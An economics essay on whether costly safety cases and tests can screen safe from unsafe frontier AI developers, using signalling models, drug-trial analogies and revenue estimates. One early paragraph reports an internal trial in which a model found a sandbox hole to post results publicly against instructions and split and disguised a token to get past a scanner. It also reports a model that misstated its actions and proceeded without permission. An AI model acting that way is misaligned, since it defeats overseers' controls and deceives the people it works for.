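# Costly safety documentation as a screen for AI developers who know more than regulators

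## What regulators ask for and what developers know

Frontier AI developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before such a company releases a new model, a regulator may require it to explain in writing why the release is safe enough. The most demanding form of that explanation is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear operators, railways and aircraft makers wrote safety cases long before AI companies took up the idea.

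Regulators ask for such documents because developers know more than they do. The developer ran the training and the tests, and its staff were there when something went wrong. Economists call knowledge that only one party has *private information*, and here it is what the developer knows about its system's risks and the regulator doesn't. Requiring documents may not reveal any of this information, since a developer with an unsafe system can write them too. Whether the regulator learns anything from them depends on whether complying is costlier or riskier for developers with unsafe systems than for those with safe ones.

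### What a developer can know

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large group of researchers, point out that developers know what data went into a model and that much of this information stays undisclosed. The data shape what the model can do. For example, researchers have kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats by filtering the training set. Without access to the data, a regulator cannot tell whether anyone filtered them. Companies have legitimate reasons for withholding this information, such as trade secrets and security, but secrecy can also hide copyrighted or unlicensed material. An outsider cannot easily rebuild the model to check, since developing a state-of-the-art one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

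Developers can also keep test results private. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of how well it adheres to what people want. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it continued with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. Had the company released the model anyway and withheld the results, a regulator might have had to find the regression by using the product. Such dependence on developers for information is common. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) observe in *Catastrophic Liability* that, because AI companies are opaque, the companies themselves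 or evaluators they hire do most of the checking of safety claims.

Safeguards also fail inside companies, out of public view. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model built to work alone for long stretches. On one task, the model was told to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox meant to cut it off from the outside, then posted the results to a public code repository. On another task, a scanner blocked it for using an authentication token, so it split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them at run time. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this sort of behaviour. The company paused access, built new safeguards, restored limited access, and told the public some weeks later.

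Outsiders are especially likely to miss incidents that stop short of harm. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers report these near misses to governments. It notes that the public AI Incident Database, which had about 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from systems already in use.

Doubts among staff are even harder to discover, because nobody may have written them down. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, who can see some of the company's unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to its engineers. Mowshowitz reports the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently,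 so an assessor working inside the company can still learn things it cannot pass on. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that it declined.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a regulator may not even know about a model that a company uses only in-house. The regulator has no independent way to find out which of these models exist, what they can do or what staff use them for, and it cannot request documentation from a developer if it does not know that the law covers that developer.

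Letting the regulator test the model itself would help a good deal, but tests show how the model behaves, and some of what matters is a record of the developer's decisions. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), on disputes between AI companies and people seeking evidence from them, treats internal documentation as an advantage separate from access to the model. This documentation contains design decisions and organisational knowledge that an outsider could hardly infer, and firms generally treat it as highly confidential for the same reason.

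A developer can know more than a regulator and still not know how dangerous its system is. Bengio and colleagues stress that developers cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge from training, and OpenAI's long-running model surprised OpenAI. The simplest economic models assume that a developer knows its *type* (the private fact to be revealed), which is either safe or unsafe. A real developer has something closer to a better-informed guess, which a regulator would still want to hear.

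### The documents

Developers already write several kinds of safety document, which vary widely in how much they commit the developer to do. The most general is a published safety framework. METR, a research organisation, introduced the concept in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these policies as protocols that AI companies intend to use to keep their models' risks at an acceptable level. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and lists the precautions that apply once a model crosses a threshold. One example is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which covers the models that Californian and European rules single out. Because a framework applies to all of a company's frontier models, a regulator learns little from it about the next one.

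A system card or model card comes with a particular model and describes its purpose, benchmark results and safety features. A model report also covers one model, but the developer has to keep it current. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* (2026), OpenAI has committed under European rules to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations add risk.

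*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, only the authorities receive the full technical documentation of a general-purpose model, while firms that build products on the model get a high-level subset.

A safety case demands more of its author than any of these. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, whose definition later reports on AI safety have taken up, divide it into a scope, an objective (the top-level claim), arguments and evidence. The developer has to argue about an outcome. It isn't enough to show that staff followed a checklist or ran the best available tests; the developer must explain why the results give sufficient reason to think the system safe enough. Their own sketch, somewhat shortened, looks like this:

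| Part | In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Scope | Anyone with a free online account can use the model. An AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The developer must write a new case once the model has improved beyond a stated margin. |
| Claim | The model does not pose unacceptable risk, meaning a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. |
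| Argument | The model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempted to. To do so it would have to cross certain capability "red lines", and it crosses none of them. |
| Evidence | Expert consultation on where the red lines lie; results and code from capability tests; a report by outside testers who attacked the model; a forecast of how far later improvements could raise its capabilities. |

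The argument connecting the evidence to the safety claim is easy to skip. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), written from a safety engineering perspective, criticises a published AI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. A low test score is a reason to release a model only if somebody explains why a model with that score could not do the harm. A developer with unfavourable private information should find that explanation uncomfortable to write. If the developer in the sketch knows that its testers used weak prompts, or that an earlier round of tests went worse, it must either admit this or write a sentence that it has reason to doubt.

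Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that most AI developers write the safety case once the model is finished and argue that testers found nothing wrong with it, whereas in older industries the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Aircraft engines, they say, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and testing is just one step. If they are right, a safety case that starts at the release decision will tend to leave out the training choices that a regulator has the most trouble seeing. It can then become what safety engineers call "paper safety", an exercise that merely confirms what its writers had already decided.

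### Who should have to justify what

A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. Buhl and colleagues give developers' greater knowledge as one reason for this approach. A regulator could instead prescribe particular tests and safeguards, but to do that well it would have to know which practices are adequate, and for frontier AI it mostly doesn't. The expertise is in the companies, although several governments have set up AI safety institutes to catch up. Developers also learn about new models earlier, and some of what they know is tacit and would be hard to convey even under a duty to share it. Buhl and colleagues therefore argue that it is more efficient for the developer to work out which practices suffice and justify them, and for the regulator to review the justification. There are only a handful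 of frontier developers, and they can probably bear the expense.

This argument is persuasive about who should do the work, but it doesn't settle whether the regulator can believe what it reads. The same gap in knowledge makes it hard for the regulator to check. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers have to use judgement, so inadequate safety cases might sometimes pass. They also think it is unclear whether rules or safety cases are easier to game when a developer has an incentive to get round the regulator's aims.

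Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, approach the burden of proof by considering how companies evade regulation. When the regulator has to prove that a company fell short, the company benefits from whatever the regulator cannot see. Moving the burden onto the company reduces this advantage. But the company will still use what it knows strategically, and they argue that the regulator has to account for this when setting the terms of market entry.

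### Three reasons to require a document

A regulator might require a safety case to make the developer do safety work. A developer that has to write up its hazards may find one and fix it, even if no official reads the document. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) is mostly about this kind of work. OpenAI thinks structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026) that the reviewers would be several of OpenAI's senior managers, each with a veto. Those managers can ask staff directly what they know, so the company need not rely on the document to find out.

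A regulator might also want information to judge the system or write better policy, or it might want to keep unsafe developers out of the market. Singh and colleagues define this last aim as a market in which companies that fall short of the standard expect to lose money by entering, and so choose to stay out, while companies that meet it still find entry worthwhile.

A requirement can achieve one of these aims without the others. Buhl and colleagues discuss a rule under which developers would submit safety cases to a regulator with no power to stop a release, which might inform the regulator without excluding anyone. A requirement can also be so expensive that it keeps out every small firm, careful or careless, in which case the regulator mainly learns which firms can afford it. Getting developers to do the safety work may well be the best reason to ask for documents, but it doesn't depend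 on the regulator being able to tell an honest document from a dishonest one. The discussion from here on is about informing the regulator and keeping unsafe developers out, which both depend on that ability. An *informative requirement* is one whose result should change a rational regulator's estimate of the system's risk.

### Signalling and screening

Someone selling a used car knows whether it is sound, but the buyer does not. If she offers to pay for any repairs in the first year, the promise will probably cost her little if the car is sound and much more if it is bad, so the offer gives the buyer some reason to think the car is sound. This is *signalling*, in which the informed party moves first and takes a costly action to show its type. The buyer could instead move first by saying he will pay the full price only for a car with the same one-year warranty, which would cost the seller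 the same as before. This is *screening*, in which the uninformed party moves first and sets terms under which different types choose differently.

If owners of sound cars give the warranty and owners of bad cars refuse, the buyer can tell them apart, which economists call a *separating outcome*. In a *pooling outcome*, either all owners give the warranty or none do, and the buyer learns nothing from it. All of them may give it because the full price is high enough that even the owner of a bad car gains by doing so, or because the small print excludes everything that tends to break. If the warranty is too burdensome, nobody gives it. If some owners of bad cars give it and others don't, the warranty is encouraging but not conclusive. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), a model of people who use AI to demonstrate their ability, includes a similar case, called partial pooling. In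 that model, a change that stops everyone from sending the same signal does not necessarily restore full information.

A compulsory safety case is a screen, because the regulator sets the terms and the developer then decides how to respond. A safety framework that a company publishes before any law requires one is closer to a signal. In a separating outcome, a developer with an unsafe system holds it back or files a visibly weaker case than a developer with a safe one. In a pooling outcome, both file long, well-written cases, and the regulator learns nothing new about which system is safe.

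The warranty has an advantage over most safety documents, because it costs the owner of a bad car more than the owner of a good one. The owner of a bad car has to pay for more repairs, however well she writes. It is much less clear that a hundred pages of argument cost more to produce for an unsafe model than for a safe one.

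## How the cost of documentation can separate safe from unsafe developers

The economist Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a cost can reveal information. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit and others produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart before hiring. Schooling doesn't make anyone more productive, but it is harder for the less productive workers, costing them 1 per unit compared with 0.5 for the others. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Getting that much schooling raises a worker's pay by 1, but it costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive worker 0.75. Only the more productive workers get it, so employers end up paying each worker what that worker produces.

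Workers signal in Spence's model, whereas Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz study screening in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976). In their model, insurers can't tell which customers are high-risk, so they offer two policies, one with full cover at a high price and a cheaper one that leaves the customer to pay part of any loss. High-risk customers buy the full cover and low-risk customers buy the cheaper policy. Low-risk customers are worse off under this sorting because they go without the full cover they would have liked.

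A regulator who demands a safety case offers developers a simpler menu: supply the evidence and deploy, or stay off the market.

### The condition for separation

Let e be the rigour the regulator demands, meaning how many hazards the developer must address, how thoroughly it must test and how well it must support each claim. Assume for now that the regulator can see how rigorous the documentation is. Let V be what the developer gains by deploying the system instead of holding it back, and c its cost per unit of rigour. S and U denote the safe and unsafe developers. Past spending on training doesn't matter here, because neither developer can recover that money whatever it decides.

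A developer that complies ends up with V − c·e, and one that stays out gets nothing. So:

- The unsafe developer stays out if V_U ≤ c_U·e, which means e must be at least V_U/c_U.
- The safe developer enters if V_S ≥ c_S·e, which means e can be at most V_S/c_S.

(If a developer would exactly break even, assume that the unsafe one stays out and the safe one enters.) A level of rigour that does both exists only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum:

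V_U/c_U ≤ V_S/c_S

Rearranging gives c_U/c_S ≥ V_U/V_S. If an unsafe developer stands to gain twice as much from deployment as a safe one, each unit of rigour has to cost the unsafe developer at least twice as much.

Suppose deployment is worth 100 to both developers, and a unit of rigour costs the safe one 2 and the unsafe one 5. Then the required level of rigour, e, must be at least 100/5 = 20 to deter the unsafe developer and at most 100/2 = 50 to keep deployment worthwhile for the safe one.

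| Rigour demanded | Safe developer's net gain | Unsafe developer's net gain | Who enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 50 | Both |
| 20 | 60 | 0 | Only the safe one |
| 40 | 20 | −100 | Only the safe one |
| 60 | −20 | −200 | Neither |

If the regulator requires a documentation level of 10, both developers submit safety cases, so submission alone doesn't help it tell them apart. Any level from 20 to 50 separates the developers. The cheapest of these is 20, which costs the safe developer 40. Requiring more than 20 raises that developer's costs without giving the regulator more information.

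Now suppose the unsafe developer would gain 300. This is plausible because it may have left out safeguards that slow the product down or turn away paying customers. To keep it out, the regulator must demand 60 units. That would cost the safe developer 120, more than the 100 it would gain, so no requirement would lead only the safe developer to file. Demanding 55 units would be worse. The safe developer would still stay out, because filing would cost it 110, but the unsafe one would file at a cost of 275 and keep 25. A regulator who took the filing as a sign of safety would mistake the unsafe developer for a safe one. With these costs, separation is possible only if the unsafe developer's gain is no more than 250, or two and a half times the safe one's.

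### A cost that is the same for everyone

Much of the work in a safety document probably costs both developers about the same, because somebody has to describe the model, fill in the forms, format the results and answer the regulator's letters whether or not the model is dangerous. If the whole requirement is a flat cost F, a developer enters if the value it gets from deployment, V, is at least F. If deployment is worth the same to both, either both enter or neither does, however large F is. If it is worth 100 to the safe developer and 300 to the unsafe one, a flat cost of 200 admits only the unsafe one. A flat cost therefore sorts developers by how much they have to gain, which separates safe from unsafe only when unsafe systems are also less profitable.

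Real requirements mix the two kinds of cost, and the flat part makes separation more expensive for the safe developer. Suppose that in the earlier example, where both developers would gain 100, each must also spend 50 on filling in forms. The unsafe developer now has only 50 left to gain, so 10 units of rigour are enough to deter it instead of 20. The safe developer saves 20 on rigour but spends 50 on forms, so its total cost rises from 40 to 70. A regulator who wants to separate developers at low cost should therefore cut requirements that cost both the same and ask for more of what an unsafe developer finds harder.

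Drug regulation usefully concentrates the cost of approval in experiments. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares AI rules with those of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a drug before anyone can market it. The company submits a massive dossier, but writing up the experiments is a small part of the work. Most of the cost comes from the experiments themselves, which the agency observes and regulates before it makes its decision.

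Recent revenue gives a rough idea of how large V is for a frontier developer. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to interim figures from its amended stock-market filing, reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter at $10 billion, but that figure is unaudited and comes from an unnamed person. The two companies have also counted revenue differently in the past, so the comparison is rough.

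Suppose a safety case takes 100 people half a year, and each costs the company $1 million a year, for a total of $50 million. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in that much about every six and a half hours, and OpenAI about every eleven. If an unsafe developer had to pay two and a half times as much, as in the example above, its bill would be $125 million, or about 16 hours of Anthropic's revenue. These staffing numbers are assumptions, but even a bill ten times larger would equal a few days' revenue.

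Revenue overstates what a developer gains by releasing one model, because its older models would keep selling without the new one and serving customers takes expensive computers. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. Suppose, then, that holding a model back would cost the company only a tenth of one quarter's revenue, about $1.7 billion. Documentation would have to cost an unsafe developer in that position at least as much to deter it. At the same ratio of costs, a safe developer would have to spend about $680 million, nearly fourteen times the cost I assumed for a safety case.

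Buhl and colleagues are very likely right that frontier developers can afford the documentation, but a careless company can afford it as easily as a careful one of the same size. The cost of writing alone is too small to deter either, and AI drafting will reduce it further.

### Large and small developers

Since V matters so much, a requirement will treat large and small developers differently even when their systems are equally safe. Keep the costs of 2 and 5 per unit of rigour, and suppose deployment is worth 100 to a small developer and 1,000 to a large one. Rigour from 20 to 50 separates the small developers, and rigour from 200 to 500 separates the large ones. No single level does both:

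| Developer | Rigour of 30 | Rigour of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Small and safe | Files | Stays out |
| Small and unsafe | Stays out | Stays out |
| Large and safe | Files | Files |
| Large and unsafe | Files | Stays out |

If the regulator sets the lower bar, it lets in large unsafe developers, but if it sets the higher one, it loses small safe developers. A single bar can separate all the safe developers from the unsafe ones only if the large developers' gain is at most two and a half times the small ones', the same ratio as the costs. The gains of frontier companies and start-ups differ by much more than that. The regulator could instead require more rigour from developers with more to gain commercially, which would separate safe from unsafe in both groups, provided it could estimate those gains.

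That estimate is hard to make from outside. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* story, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Four times the third-quarter figure would be $40 billion. The measures differ because the $50 billion includes a projection from recent usage, and both numbers come from unnamed people. The regulator would also need to know how much of the income depends on releasing the next model now, which is even harder to observe.

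The simple model also leaves out the value to large companies of a good reputation with the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug company earns most from its newest products, so its profits depend on a stream of future approvals, and even a very profitable firm has a strong reason to behave well in its dealings with the agency. A large developer that expects to return with a new model every few months might value its reputation in the same way. In the model, this would lower V_U, because deploying an unsafe system now would put later approvals at risk. This effect depends on the regulator being able to refuse those approvals and being likely to find out what went wrong.

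The regulator can also learn from test results, not only from a firm's willingness to pay. Carpenter and Ezell describe a model of approval that Carpenter published with Michael Ting in 2007. The firm starts out knowing its product's quality more precisely than the regulator does, but both see the result of every experiment. A large firm can pay for more experiments than a small one, but it can't as easily get good results from a bad product. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that real drug companies see parts of their late-stage trial records that the regulator doesn't. AI developers can withhold much more, since a regulator may not know that a test took place.

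### Is an unsafe system really dearer to document?

In the example, we assumed that each unit of rigour costs the unsafe developer more, and there are some good reasons to expect this in practice. A careful developer already has much of its evidence because it kept records of its training choices, tested the model during development and wrote down why it thought each safeguard was adequate. A careless developer has to reconstruct all of this at the end. Its tests also turn up more failures, and it has to either fix each one and test again or explain why the failure doesn't matter, which can be difficult.

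But careful developers look harder for problems, so they have more to document. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He thought the number was representative of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. If so, a company that hadn't searched would have a similar number of issues but know of far fewer to document.

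Suppose a careful developer's system has 100 hazards and the developer finds 80 of them, while a careless developer's system has 200 and the developer finds 40. If developers must explain every known hazard, the careful one has twice as much to explain, even though its system has half as many hazards. Documentation then costs the careful developer more than the careless one. If we swap the costs in the first example, so that a unit of rigour costs the safe developer 5 and the unsafe one 2, any requirement between 20 and 50 drives out the safe developer and lets in the unsafe one.

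Candid documentation can also hurt a developer's reputation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises the risk reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google have published because they often reveal things that are alarming or embarrassing for the companies. A company could avoid the embarrassment by writing a blander report. He doubts that anyone could specify requirements for these reports that a determined company would find hard to game. He thinks the reports are good to the extent that their writers follow the spirit of the exercise.

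Which developer faces the higher cost therefore depends on what the regulator counts as rigour. If it counts explained hazards, it penalises the developer that looked for them. If it demands a thorough search, to a standard it can check, the careless developer has to find its other 160 hazards as well, and having more hazards in its system then raises its costs. This makes the search the important part of the requirement. An unsafe developer also has reason to fear what the tests in that search will show.

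The model also assumes that the unsafe developer knows it is unsafe. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) studies a developer that sincerely expects its system to do less harm than the rest of society expects, and a regulator that can't observe this expectation. A developer like this decides whether to file based on the cost it expects. If it wrongly believes its system is safe, it expects the cost that a safe developer would face.

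An unsafe developer that believes it is safe may discover its mistake too late for the cost to deter it. Suppose the regulator demands 30 units of rigour. A developer that knew it was unsafe would expect to pay 150 for a gain of 100, and would stay out. An overconfident one expects to pay 60, and files. Halfway through, it has spent 75 and realises that the rest will cost another 75. It can't recover the first 75, and spending 75 more still brings in 100, so it finishes. The cost therefore deters only developers that anticipate it. Guerreiro and colleagues avoid relying on the developer's opinion of its own safety by having the regulator decide using information from a trial.

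### Delay

Meeting a requirement takes time, and the delay may hurt a frontier developer more than the work does. On 30 November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing to follow them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), quotes the passage on delay. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

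Mathur reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects and was moving more than 100 others, about 2% of the roughly 5,300 people it employed in September. It postponed some product launches as well, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026).

A regulator who takes six weeks to read a document may impose a far larger cost on a developer than one who asks for another hundred pages. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue over six weeks is about $7.7 billion. Delaying a new model by six weeks would cost it much less than that, because it would still be selling its existing models and would lose only the revenue the new one would have added. If that is a tenth of the total, the delay costs about $770 million, or about fifteen times the $50 million cost of a safety case.

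A large cost separates safe from unsafe developers only if it is larger for the unsafe ones or if they have less to gain. Each week of delay loses a week of extra sales whether or not the model is safe, so delay is roughly another flat cost. It could deter an unsafe developer more if that developer got ahead by skipping safety work and its lead won't last. Suppose two developers each earn 10 a week from a new model, the safe one for 100 weeks and the unsafe one for only 10, until customers move to a better product. A ten-week delay takes 100 from each, which leaves the safe developer with 900 and the unsafe one with nothing. The delay therefore deters the unsafe developer, but it wouldn't if that developer could keep its early customers for years.

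Delay can also be less of a burden for a developer with worse security. A company with serious holes in its security can use the six weeks to fix them, while one whose security was already excellent would mostly be waiting. Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. This is some evidence that the company cares about the standard, but also an admission that it hadn't met it. An outsider could reasonably become more confident in Anthropic's intentions and less confident in the security it had in November.

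Outsiders also have trouble measuring the delay, because only the company knows when it would otherwise have started. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it normally would. Another replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would probably blow the whistle. A third thought OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, waiting set Anthropic back less relative to OpenAI. Amodei has described an earlier delay that is easier to interpret, because the company already had a product and chose not to sell it. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure of the model's safety properties, though this account too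 comes from Amodei.

A public delay can also earn back some of its cost. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors were also reacting to other news that day. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and other software firms fell because the same essay said Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own. Still, an unsafe developer could gain the same goodwill for as long as people believed it, so an announced delay is a weaker signal than its gross cost suggests.

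This reasoning applies to a delay that a company chooses. If the law imposes the same wait on everyone, the regulator learns nothing from it unless some developers stay out as a result. Amodei proposes a compulsory wait of about 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, according to Mynavi News. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the new model, which it can do even if careful and careless companies wait equally long.

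### What separation costs society

In the first example, the safe developer spends 40 to be believed. If the documentation work makes the system no safer, society loses that 40, because engineers spent their time proving what the developer already knew instead of building or fixing something. A fee of 40 would leave the money with the government, but it wouldn't separate safe from unsafe developers in this example because both would pay the same amount. Taxes tied to expected harm don't fully solve the problem either. Guerreiro and colleagues find that such taxes can lead to the right decision about full release but may encourage too much experimentation before it.

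Safe developers pay this cost because unsafe ones exist, and the total is highest when nearly all developers are safe. With nine safe developers and one unsafe one, the cheapest separating requirement costs the safe developers 360 in total and prevents the unsafe one from gaining 100. The requirement is therefore worth having only if the unsafe release would have done more than 460 of harm to everyone else. With 99 safe developers and one unsafe one, the harm would have to exceed 4,060. Almost any plausible documentation cost would be justified for a system with a real chance of killing a thousand people, but not for one that might give bad restaurant advice.

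Spence's assumption that schooling teaches nothing probably doesn't hold for safety cases. A developer that has to search for hazards may fix some of them, and the value of those fixes offsets some of the waste. This also gives the regulator a reason to prefer requirements to look for hazards over requirements to describe them, regardless of how well each separates developers. However, a regulator that doesn't know V_U or c_U will tend to add a safety margin, which can be expensive. If it demands 50 units of documentation when 20 would have been enough, the safe developer's cost rises from 40 to 100, which equals its entire gain from deployment.

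Small safe developers may leave well before that point, and customers would lose the products those developers would have built. But having fewer developers might make the regulator's job easier. Callander and Li (2024), cited by Guerreiro and colleagues, find that when firms know more than the regulator about a technology's effects, stronger competition makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information from them. If that result carries over to frontier AI, a costly requirement could leave the regulator better informed about the few large companies that remain.

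## Evidence that an unsafe developer expects to fail

If documentation costs an unsafe developer two or three times as much as a safe one, it can separate them only when they have fairly similar amounts to gain from approval. A test that unsafe systems usually fail can separate developers whose potential gains differ much more, because even if both pay the same to take it, the unsafe one has only a small chance of approval.

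*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with drug companies. Each company knows whether its drug works and can pay $10 million for a clinical trial, which effective drugs pass 80% of the time and ineffective ones 5% of the time. Suppose approval is worth $100 million. A company with an ineffective drug would spend $10 million for an average return of $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial, and every drug that reaches the market works. Now suppose approval is worth $1 billion. The average return on an ineffective drug rises to $50 million, a profit of $40 million, so companies with ineffective drugs will want to run the trial too. If companies test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs will be ineffective.

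The trial is equally accurate in both cases. It is still informative in the second, where about 95% of the candidates but only 56% of the approved drugs are useless, though it no longer keeps the bad companies out.

### How low the pass rate has to be

Let C be the cost of producing the evidence, which the developer must spend before it sees the result, and let V again be the gain from deployment. Let p_U be the *pass rate of unsafe systems*, the probability that an unsafe system meets the evidence standard and wins approval by mistake, and p_S the probability that a safe system passes. An unsafe developer that takes the test expects to gain p_U·V − C, so it stays out when

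p_U ≤ C/V

The safe developer enters when p_S is at least C/V. If the two have different amounts to gain, the full condition is

p_U·V_U ≤ C ≤ p_S·V_S

Some value of C satisfies this only if p_S/p_U is at least V_U/V_S. This resembles the condition for documentation costs, with pass rates in place of costs, but pass rates can differ by far more than costs can. In the drug example, an effective drug is 16 times as likely to pass as an ineffective one, but it is hard to imagine a document that costs an unsafe developer 16 times as much to write as it costs a safe one.

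In the earlier example, the unsafe developer would gain 300 from deployment and the safe one 100, and no documentation requirement could separate them. A test could, if it costs each of them 10 and safe systems pass it 80% of the time and unsafe ones 2%. The safe developer would then expect to gain 70 and the unsafe one to lose 4.

One test can also screen both large and small developers. Suppose deployment is worth 100 to small developers and 1,000 to large ones, the test still costs 10, and unsafe systems pass 1% of the time. Safe developers of either size would profit from taking the test. On average, a large unsafe developer would only break even and a small one would lose 9, so neither has a reason to take it.

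Even a fee that is the same for every developer is useful here, because it deters those that will probably get nothing in return.

### What drug trials suggest

The rule that the pass rate should not exceed C/V comes from the economist Aleksey Tetenov. In *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016), he studies a company that knows how good its innovation is and a regulator that doesn't. He shows that the regulator can screen out every proposal it wouldn't want by committing in advance to a test with this pass rate.

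Drug regulators already use statistical tests that fix the chance of wrongly approving a useless drug, by convention often at 5%. Tetenov's *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), an earlier version of the work, shows that this number is hard to justify by caution alone. A regulator who only wanted the better of two treatments would approve the new one whenever the evidence favoured it even slightly, and so would approve half of the treatments that were no better than the old one. To prefer a 5% test, the regulator would have to count harm from a wrong approval 102 times as heavily as an equal loss from a wrong rejection. Tetenov's explanation for strict tests is that, when they work, they keep companies from submitting bad proposals at all.

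His argument is strongest when bad proposals are plentiful. He notes that anyone could invent thousands of worthless school reforms, and if the test were easy enough, it would be worth submitting them all. A regulator who fears the worst possible mix of proposals should therefore deter every bad one, while a regulator with a definite estimate of the mix would set a somewhat easier test, accepting a few slightly harmful proposals to approve more good ones. Since there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, their regulator has less reason to fear many bad proposals, though one bad release could do much more harm than one bad school reform.

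In the lecture slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), Tetenov calculates that the highest pass rate that still deters is about 15% for an average drug in Phase III, the last and most expensive stage of trials. He divides the average cost of the trials, $119.2 million, by the profit from approval, about $802 million, to get 14.9%. The $802 million is the average research spending per approved drug, which Tetenov uses as a stand-in for profit because another study had found the two to be roughly equal.

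By this estimate, a 5% test is stricter than necessary for the average drug. But drugs in the top tenth sell about five and a half times as much, which lowers the limit to 2.7%. A single 5% test therefore wouldn't deter a company that expected its ineffective drug to sell that well.

Bates and colleagues look at a company trying to cheat as cheaply as possible. They assume a Phase III cost of only $50 million and calculate the expected profit from submitting a placebo under three simplified versions of US rules:

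| Rule | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial at a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Either of two trials succeeds | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

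The last rule is looser than the US Food and Drug Administration's usual practice, but the agency did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a significant result and one without. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to reputation, insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs and the agency's other checks, so the true profits from cheating would be lower.

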